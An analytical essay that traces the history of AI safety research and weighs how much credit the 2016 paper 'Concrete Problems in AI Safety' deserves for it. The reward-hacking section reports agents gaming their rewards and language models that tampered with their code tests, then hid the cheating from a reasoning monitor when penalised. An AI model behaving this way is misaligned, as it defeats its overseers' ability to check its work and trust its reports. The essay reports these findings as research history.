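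The same people then extended the method and applied it to language models. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added recordings of expert play, because an agent that explores at random produces clips too similar for comparisons to teach it much. In 2019 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei and Christiano, applied preference learning to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A 2020 project used it to train models to summarise text, and in 2022 OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Christiano and Schulman worked on InstructGPT. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in almost the same way.

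In 2016 "scalable oversight" meant coping with evaluations that take too much time or money to make often. Researchers now mostly use the term for a harder problem, judging work that people could not assess reliably even if they took their time. An early proposal, from *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), was to have two systems argue in front of a human judge. Scalable oversight makes up 5% to 7% of safety papers in the recent conference counts.

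### Reward hacking

The literature on reward hacking was small and rather odd in 2016. Amodei and colleagues describe an evolutionary program that was supposed to design a circuit to keep time but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. In theoretical work, Ring and Orseau had argued in 2011 that a reinforcement-learning agent able to control its own observations would choose to deceive itself.

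In December 2016, Clark and Amodei described an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but scored highly while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Leike and colleagues rebuilt the race as a grid and added a garden where the agent can make all the tomatoes look watered by putting a bucket over its head. These examples became well known, but reward hacking still made up only a small part of the keyword count that ended in 2019.

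Reward hacking reappeared once researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the text. The people comparing summaries liked this, possibly because copying made the summaries quick to check. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, its score from the large one rose at first and then fell, while its score from the small one kept rising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned that a learned reward function might be hacked in this way.

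Some later models that were rewarded when their code passed its tests learned to tamper with the tests. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) caught an OpenAI model doing this when they had a second model read its written reasoning. When they penalised the suspicious reasoning, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

By then nearly nine years had passed since the 2016 paper. The timing fits the spread of reinforcement learning in language models much better than it fits the paper's publication. Amodei and colleagues correctly predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments became more complex, but their prediction didn't cause the increase. They gave later researchers a name for the problem and a catalogue of ways it happens.

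Papers on reward hacking are hard to count, partly because the name varies. "AI Safety Gridworlds" calls the problem "reward gaming" and a 2021 list calls it "proxy gaming", so a search for "reward hacking" could miss both.

### Safe exploration and distributional shift

Two reviews of safe exploration, from 2014 and 2015, preceded "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Engineers could already keep a learning helicopter from crashing by programming it to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Researchers had also worked on more general methods, such as optimising for the worst case or letting an agent experiment only where it could recover from any mistake. The paper pointed out that nobody had yet tried the risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks.

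Seventeen months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, Leike and colleagues still hadn't seen much work that combined safe exploration with deep reinforcement learning. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid during training. It comes close to the benchmark that the 2016 paper had asked for, but once again one of that paper's authors, Amodei, helped to build it.

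Distributional shift is harder to trace through later research because it goes by many names. A standard remedy gives each training example a weight of p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common such an input was in training and p*(x) is how common it is in use. If noisy recordings make up 10% of the training data and 40% of real use, each noisy recording gets a weight of 4. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, and it becomes very unreliable when the inputs in use differ greatly from those in training.

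Some later work cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", including an October 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which used it to explain why errors by neural networks matter. They presented a simple method for detecting when a network is probably wrong or has been given an unfamiliar input, and tested it on images, text and speech. Many others have since worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs. But related papers on image recognition were appearing at the same time, including one by Bendale and Boult in 2016 on recognising objects of unknown kinds, and any company that sells a classifier has a commercial reason to make it work outside the laboratory.

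Neither topic has a yearly count that runs from well before 2016 to well after it, so nobody can say whether its growth changed. Robustness research grew fast from about 2017, but most of that research concerned adversarial examples, so its growth doesn't show whether growth in either topic changed.

### The topics left out

Neither interpretability nor red-teaming was among the five problems, yet both rank high in the recent conference counts.

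Interpretability was not one of the five problems, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes research on transparency, along with the other related topics, as urgent and very promising. Olah, who shared first authorship with Amodei, was already studying what happens inside neural networks in 2016 and later made it his main work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Any influence the paper had on interpretability came more through him than through its list of problems.

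Red-teaming owes more to computer security and research on adversarial examples than to "Concrete Problems." It became a large subject after 2022, once there were chatbots to attack. Red-teamers usually try to make a chatbot answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Much of that training relies on human preferences, so without preference training, red-teamers would have had different and probably less work.

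### A critique and a revised list

Two groups revised the 2016 list in nearly opposite ways. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real-world failures. They posted the paper in 2024 but probably wrote it around 2020, the date of the newest work it cites. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, wrote a new list "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". Their group included Schulman and Steinhardt, who had also co-written the 2016 paper.

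| Problem in 2016 | Raji and Dobbe | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Tested on the Netflix Prize | Kept, as unintended consequences |
| Reward hacking | Not tested | Kept, as proxy gaming |
| Scalable oversight | Tested on IBM Watson | No heading of its own |
| Safe exploration | Tested on Uber and Tesla crashes | No heading of its own |
| Distributional shift | Not tested | Kept, under robustness |

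Raji and Dobbe discussed safe exploration using the case of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a way to supervise its operators, but managers rarely reviewed their behavior. US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla crash of 2016, the driver could have taken control but didn't, partly because he had come to rely on the automation. In both cases people did not use the safety mechanism they had, and no reward function would have fixed that.

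Their other cases fit the problems less well. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. The release was a company's decision, whereas a side effect in the 2016 sense comes from an agent's actions. Raji and Dobbe argue that the 2016 definition misses such decisions, since powerful companies may knowingly accept harm to others.

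A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, which was trained on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept it from using patients' records. Doctors then changed their guidelines for lung cancer after a drug trial that included only four lung-cancer patients, too few for Watson to adapt to. Raji and Dobbe classify this as a scalable oversight problem, though a change in guidelines after training is closer to distributional shift.

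These cases are few and were chosen to match each definition, so they cannot show how often accidents have organisational causes. But they do show that solving the 2016 problems as stated could still fail to prevent some deaths. Dobbe has kept up the criticism, most recently in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept to technical research but broadened its scope. They proposed four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring covered hidden "backdoors", which an attacker plants during training, and abilities that appear unexpectedly as models get larger. Systemic safety included using machine learning to defend computer networks. Oversight still appears in a passage on systems that deceive the people who rate them, and safe exploration in some advice about cautious agents.

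Monitoring was not new either, since it had been one of Steinhardt's workshop themes in 2016. Interpretability, which soon became the largest subfield, still had no heading of its own, although the list included the need for tools to inspect models.

The 2016 list stayed in use alongside the 2021 one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents both and observes that the 2021 list covers more than the 2016 list, which is mostly about alignment and robustness.

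### What the comparison shows

The topics did not grow in the order the test predicts. A small group wrote a short run of papers on side effects, the topic where the influence of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is easiest to see. Research on reward hacking grew late, after companies changed how they train models. Both of the omitted topics are now larger than scalable oversight, the only one of the five problems included in the conference counts. The evidence is uneven, since these counts leave out much of the research on small systems, but it gives little support to the idea that the list led most later researchers to their subjects.

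This result is less certain because it is unclear which side of the comparison preference training belongs on. The conference counts include it under alignment training. If those papers descend from the 2016 problem of scalable oversight, the two subfields together have 621 papers in the tracker, or 27% of the total, almost level with interpretability at 28%. In Silva's count they reach 23%, against 35% for interpretability. The test would then be close to a tie in the tracker and would fail by a smaller margin in Silva's count, instead of failing clearly.

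The omitted topics are also a poor control group if the paper indirectly contributed to research on them. Preference training helped make chatbots useful, which gave red-teamers systems to attack and interpretability researchers a reason to study how the models work. If the paper deserves credit for preference training, it also deserves credit for some of that research.

How much credit the 2016 paper deserves for this later work depends on how much it contributed to the experiments of 2017. Christiano had sketched the idea before the paper, other researchers had been training systems on human preferences since 2011, and OpenAI had hired people who wanted to do the work. The paper may have helped them agree on a plan or find collaborators at DeepMind, where three of the six authors in 2017 worked. If it brought the experiments forward by a year, it could have had a large effect on everything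 built on them, but the published papers don't show whether it did.

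## Other causes of the growth and the credit due to the 2016 framing

The *counterfactual credit* of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the difference between the safety research that happened and the research that would have happened without it. This comparison removes only the paper, so its six authors still have their jobs, collaborators and earlier writing, and everyone else who was trying to interest machine-learning researchers in safety continues to do so.

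Counterfactual credit need not add up to 100%. Suppose that 100 researchers saw both the paper and an earlier open letter, and that either would have been enough to bring them into the field. Neither gets any credit, because the other would still have brought them in, even though the field would have lost all 100 without both. If the researchers had needed both, each would get credit for all 100. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could have arrived. It assigns 50 researchers to each in either case. That may be a fair way to divide praise, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the paper.

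People who credit the 2016 framing may be making one of three claims. The *recruitment claim* is that the framing led to safety research that nobody would otherwise have done. The *relabelling claim* is that researchers began to call work already under way "safety". The *legitimacy claim* is that the framing gave the field a vocabulary and made it respectable, so a student could propose the subject to a supervisor without embarrassment.

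Some researchers may have relabelled existing work as safety research, while others may have taken up safety research because it had come to seem legitimate. Relabelling raises many of the published counts without adding any research. Legitimacy adds research only when researchers also have another reason to do it, such as a grant or a new kind of system to study.

### The case for recruitment

The recruitment claim rests on three premises:

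1. Safety research grew after the paper appeared.
2. The paper moved people who entered the field.
3. Those people would not otherwise have entered, or would have entered much later.

Every count supports the premise that safety research has grown since 2016, but growth alone is weak evidence of the cause. Several of the topics were already growing before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, and safety's share of papers at the three main conferences rose fastest in 2024, eight years later. The paper's timing best matches the rise of the phrase "AI safety", which became much more common in publications from 2017.

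The evidence that the paper drew people into safety research is anecdotal. It is mainly Amodei's recollection, in the interview Conn introduced, that people had asked to work on the paper's topics. He did not say how many. No one seems to have published a survey of what first drew safety researchers to the subject.

The claim that these researchers would not otherwise have entered the field has the least support, and Amodei's history counts against it. His interest began with failures he noticed at work. A speech recogniser that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers did terribly on noisy or accented speech, and a Google photo service labelled people of colour as gorillas. Other engineers were seeing similar failures, and some of them would have studied the problem without a research agenda.

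Anyone who wanted a safety research agenda in the summer of 2016 had several to choose from, including MIRI's. They could also have gone to the ICML workshop on reliable machine learning, which was planned before "Concrete Problems" came out, or applied to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley. Jacob Steinhardt guessed that others would have written certain robustness papers within three years, which also suggests that removing one piece of work usually delays progress rather than preventing it.

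A survey could test both of the weaker premises by asking safety researchers what they worked on before, what they read first, and what they would have done instead. Answers to the last question would be guesses, and people who joined in 2017 and left by 2020 would be hard to find, but the survey would still be more informative than another citation count.

### Testimony about the paper's influence

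Most of the available testimony supports the legitimacy claim. Amodei found the reaction more positive than he expected. He thought machine-learning researchers who had doubted the long-term worries liked the paper because it posed problems in a way that let them "actually sit down and write a paper".

Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. Researchers there insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but they raised control, transparency and bias when they described their own work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about accidents in present systems, suited that audience far better than a book about superintelligence.

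Making safety research respectable may not have changed what many researchers did. Amodei said he had never met anyone who thought that nobody should work on such problems. His interviewer, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suspected that indifference was the bigger obstacle. When Baum was working as an engineer and raised social impacts, his colleagues politely agreed and told him to get back to work.

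Amodei hoped the field would grow as a few researchers got interesting results and others followed. He called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" an agenda paper and said he was already working on follow-up experiments, partly with colleagues at Google. If he was right about what attracts researchers, those experiments probably did more to recruit people than the paper's list of problems.

Karnofsky's recommendation is good evidence that a grant-maker found the paper useful, but four of its authors were already advising him, so he could have gotten much the same guidance without it.

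The essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a long-time member of the community worried about human extinction from AI, describes "AI safety" as a term adopted around 2015 to make that worry more legitimate. The term also covered ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and the essay gives "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of this broader use. Its author thinks the effort partly succeeded. This account supports the legitimacy and relabelling claims, but it puts the start of the change about a year before the paper.

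### The letter and grants of 2015

In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI and then held a competition for research grants. The letter and the competition are the strongest alternative to the paper as an explanation for the early growth, because they had a similar audience and came first.

The best evidence on their effect is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its staff believed that the competition had prompted AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do on safety, made the subject seem more legitimate and necessary, and opened new lines of research. They did not know how large these effects were. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the competition, which gave it a reason to see success, though its staff also wrote frankly about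 what went less well.

The competition funded 37 projects. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run it before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. He considered nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the money. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, as might the work funded by eight grants to people and organisations in the effective altruism movement. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because he had not studied the projects in depth. A funder with the project files could name only nine of 37 projects that clearly depended on the competition, so outsiders have little hope of doing better for a paper that anyone could read for free.

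Open Philanthropy also estimated how much difference its own contribution made, and found that the effect was modest. The competition would have gone ahead without it. About eight of the 37 projects had ranked too low for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and some of those might have been funded anyway if the institute had made other grants smaller. Open Philanthropy could make this estimate because a panel had ranked the proposals, but no such ranking exists of the people who read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while undecided about their careers.

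The review also directly supports the relabelling claim. Its writers had become more concerned about proposals that address safety in name only, with researchers continuing work they would have done anyway. A grant applicant has more to gain from the safety label than a reader of the 2016 paper did, but an author motivating a robustness paper could use it in the same way.

An NSF programme director also contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for similar language in a call for research on AI systems that monitor themselves. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be connected to the interest around the competition, but had no specific evidence.

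The competition gave out little money. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. But the competition helped create the conditions for the 2016 paper, since Amodei sat on its review panel and Paul Christiano held one of its grants. Some of the paper's effects may therefore be partly due to the competition.

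### Money and the community it supported

Philanthropists kept funding safety research after 2015, most visibly Russell's centre and doctoral fellowships. Without salaries and student places, few people could have worked on a research agenda, however persuasive they found it.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace the community around this work to the early 2000s and to people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They study four activities that sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They also note that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his Future Fund in 2022, before his company collapsed that year.

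Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job building language models. Such a student meets the same concerns several times. Without the 2016 paper, a forum post, a career adviser or a friend could have pointed them towards similar problems. On this account, safety research is one part of a larger recruitment system, and removing one influential paper would not have stopped it.

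The study belongs to a critical literature. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the editors of the *First Monday* issue in which it appeared argue that a small group of industrialists limits what mainstream computer-science publications can print. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise says that researchers worried about existential risk have built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths.

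This explanation works better for the early years than for the recent ones, because most of the tracker's safety papers from 2026 have no known link to a safety organisation or funder. Some of their authors may have come through the forums and campus groups without mentioning them in their acknowledgements. But the community could account for most of these papers only if it were far larger than any headcount has found.

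### What machine-learning researchers think of safety research

If the framing made safety respectable, the change should appear in surveys of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked authors at leading conferences four times how much more or less society should prioritise safety research than it does now. The question covers work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and its examples include interpretability, formal verification and policy.

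| Survey | Want "more" or "much more" priority | Safety's share of papers at the three conferences that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | No count |
| June to August 2022 | 69% | 1.0% |
| October 2023 | 70% | 1.5% |
| December 2024 | 72% | 4.2% |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that nearly all of the rise between the first two surveys was in the strongest answer, "much more", which went from 14% to 33% of responses. "About the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The 2023 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. That survey also tested a wording that added work on biased models to the examples, and the answers hardly changed. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the latest results, which AI Impacts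 published in September 2026.

Opinion therefore moved before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost four months after the 2022 survey closed. It may have moved much earlier, since a separate 2019 survey of 524 conference authors also found a strong majority for giving safety more priority, although its questions differed. This timing is the best evidence for the legitimacy claim, because the change came when the 2016 framing was new and few other technical agendas were circulating.

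It is still hard to attribute the change to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The open letter and the grants had been directed at the same audience since 2015. AI Impacts also drew attention to the subject. Its *FAQ* describes the paper from its first survey as the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. None of the surveys included a question about whether respondents had read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

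The surveys have other weaknesses. Only 17% of those invited in 2022 replied, and only 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts drew its names from six venues instead of two. Portfolio notes that the latest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Researchers were also judging safety's priority against its level at the time, which had risen by 2024, so those who wanted more in 2024 were asking for a higher level than those who wanted more in 2022.

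Researchers seem to have accepted safety as a subject years before many of them worked on it. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted safety to have more priority, but only 1% of accepted papers were about it. That year 58% called Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. Only 27% thought it more valuable to work on then than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable. Between 2022 and 2024, safety's share of papers quadrupled while opinion barely moved, so something other than a change in opinion must explain why researchers took it up when they did.

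### Chat models and the growth of machine learning

The conference counts allow a rough estimate of how many safety papers the conferences' general growth can explain. Safety made up 0.96% of accepted papers in 2022. At that share, the three conferences would have accepted about 382 safety papers from 2023 to 2026.

| Safety papers in the tracker, 2019 to 2026 | Papers | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
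| Accepted from 2019 to 2022 | 114 | 5% |
| Accepted since 2023, at safety's 2022 share | 382 | 16% |
| Accepted since 2023, above that share | 1,832 | 79% |
| Total | 2,328 | 100% |

Almost four-fifths of the papers thus come from a rise in safety's share after 2022. Chat models are the most plausible cause. Anyone could question or attack them, and researchers could study the inner workings of those released openly. Companies also had a commercial reason to stop their products from giving dangerous or embarrassing answers. The arrival of chat models also changed researchers' expectations about AI progress. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers estimated the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. Their estimate moved only from 2061 to 2059 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved up to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

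Part of the 79% may not be new research, because some lines of work meet the narrow definition only once they move to language models. Nobody has measured how many papers this affects.

Governments and the public became interested at almost the same time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by leading researchers and company heads. Britain opened the institute now called the AI Security Institute that November. Researchers were writing the papers for the 2024 proceedings in those months, so dates alone are not enough to distinguish the direct effect of the models from the effect of the alarm, which was largely a reaction to them.

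Later public concern can be left out of the explanation. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, after ICLR and ICML had chosen all their papers for the year. The same article dates AI's rise to national prominence in the United States to ChatGPT.

### A limit on the direct credit

The table also shows that the 2016 paper can have led directly to at most 114 papers, or 5% of the total. That figure gives it full credit for every safety paper accepted from 2019 to 2022, and none to the open letter, the grants or the growth of the conferences.

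Other direct routes add a little. OpenAI, where several of the paper's authors worked, has at least one author on 74 of the tracker's papers. Anthropic, which Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded in 2021, has at least one on 51, and 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy. If these groups and the early papers did not overlap, and the 2016 paper got full credit for all of them, the total would be 359 papers, or 15%. Correcting for the roughly 10% of affiliations that the tracker's compilers think they missed raises this to about 17%. These assumptions are far too generous, since OpenAI already existed and Open Philanthropy had already chosen AI risk as a priority when the paper appeared.

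The 2016 paper could therefore deserve a much larger share of the credit only if it contributed indirectly, most likely through training on human preferences. Christiano, Amodei and others made this technique work with deep neural networks in 2017, and OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT. The tracker lists 621 papers on alignment training and scalable oversight combined. Adding the 485 on red-teaming and safeguards, many of which attack or protect models trained this way, gives 1,106, or 48% of the total. If the 2016 paper was necessary for the technique, close to half of the field could be credited to that paper.

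### The framing or the people

The paper's authors were involved in almost every step of the indirect route from the paper to the field's growth, so it matters whether the credit goes to them or to the paper. Christiano had sketched the idea behind the 2017 experiments before the paper appeared, and he and his colleagues could have run them without it. In that case, most of the credit would belong to them, OpenAI and DeepMind, and little to the paper's framing.

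The later organisations are also hard to credit to the paper. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and Steinhardt went on to lead a group at Berkeley, but both had worked on safety before June 2016. The paper is a good record of what they and their co-authors believed when they were mostly unknown outside machine learning. Because they later became influential, it can easily look like a cause of the growth.

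Writing the paper may still have changed what its authors did. Amodei recalled that the six discovered they shared a general perspective and then spent a good deal of time working it out together. That work joined people at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Amodei meant to keep collaborating with Google after he moved. A public agenda also commits its authors, since it would have been awkward to announce five urgent problems and then work on something else. The paper would deserve credit for any such effects, but they would have come from writing it and would have been much the same if few outsiders had adopted its framing.

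Most safety papers at machine-learning conferences now test ideas on working systems, as Amodei had urged. But machine-learning researchers work this way on every other subject, and they would probably have done the same when they turned to safety, even without his urging.

### What the limit leaves out

The 5% figure applies to one narrow count, and people who credit the paper with more have good grounds to object to it. The count omits preprints, everything before 2019 and most experiments on small systems, which is where the 2016 agenda was most influential. The 2015 grants alone had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers by the time of Open Philanthropy's review, while the tracker found nine safety papers for 2019. In Georgetown's much broader database, as much as 52% of the 2022 safety articles were beyond what general growth would have produced, so early causes could explain much more there.

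The limit also doesn't account for effects that build over time. Someone who entered the field in 2018 may have supervised students, reviewed papers and organised workshops by 2024. If the paper recruited even a few such people, or persuaded reviewers to take the subject seriously, its effect would keep growing even after readers had forgotten that the paper was the source. Researchers could then respond quickly to chat models because the methods, vocabulary and some willing supervisors were already in place.

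The best reply in favor of the paper combines these points into a claim about timing. Suppose that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" brought the whole field forward by just one year. Without it, the three conferences would have published only as many safety papers by the end of 2025 as they actually had by the end of 2024. Counting from 2019, that is 585 papers instead of 1,329. Because the field is growing so fast, a one-year delay would lower the count by 744 papers, or 56% of the total, even though all of them would have appeared a year later.

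This reply shows that the paper could have had a large effect even if the figure for its direct credit is low. But it assumes that without the paper the 2024 surge would also have come a year later, and the timing of that surge depended mostly on when chat models appeared. If the paper sped up only the early safety research, then without it ChatGPT would still have come out in November 2022, and newcomers would have started work on it at about the same time, with somewhat less earlier research to build on. To bring the surge forward by a full year, the paper must also have brought the models forward, again through preference training.

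The credit due to the paper then depends on how likely it is that it advanced chat models and safety research together by a year, rather than making no difference. If the chance is one in ten, the paper should be credited with about 6% of the safety papers up to 2025 on average. If the chance is even, the figure is 28%. Emails and planning documents from 2016 could narrow that range, since they would show whether Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues had planned the preference experiments before they wrote the list of problems.
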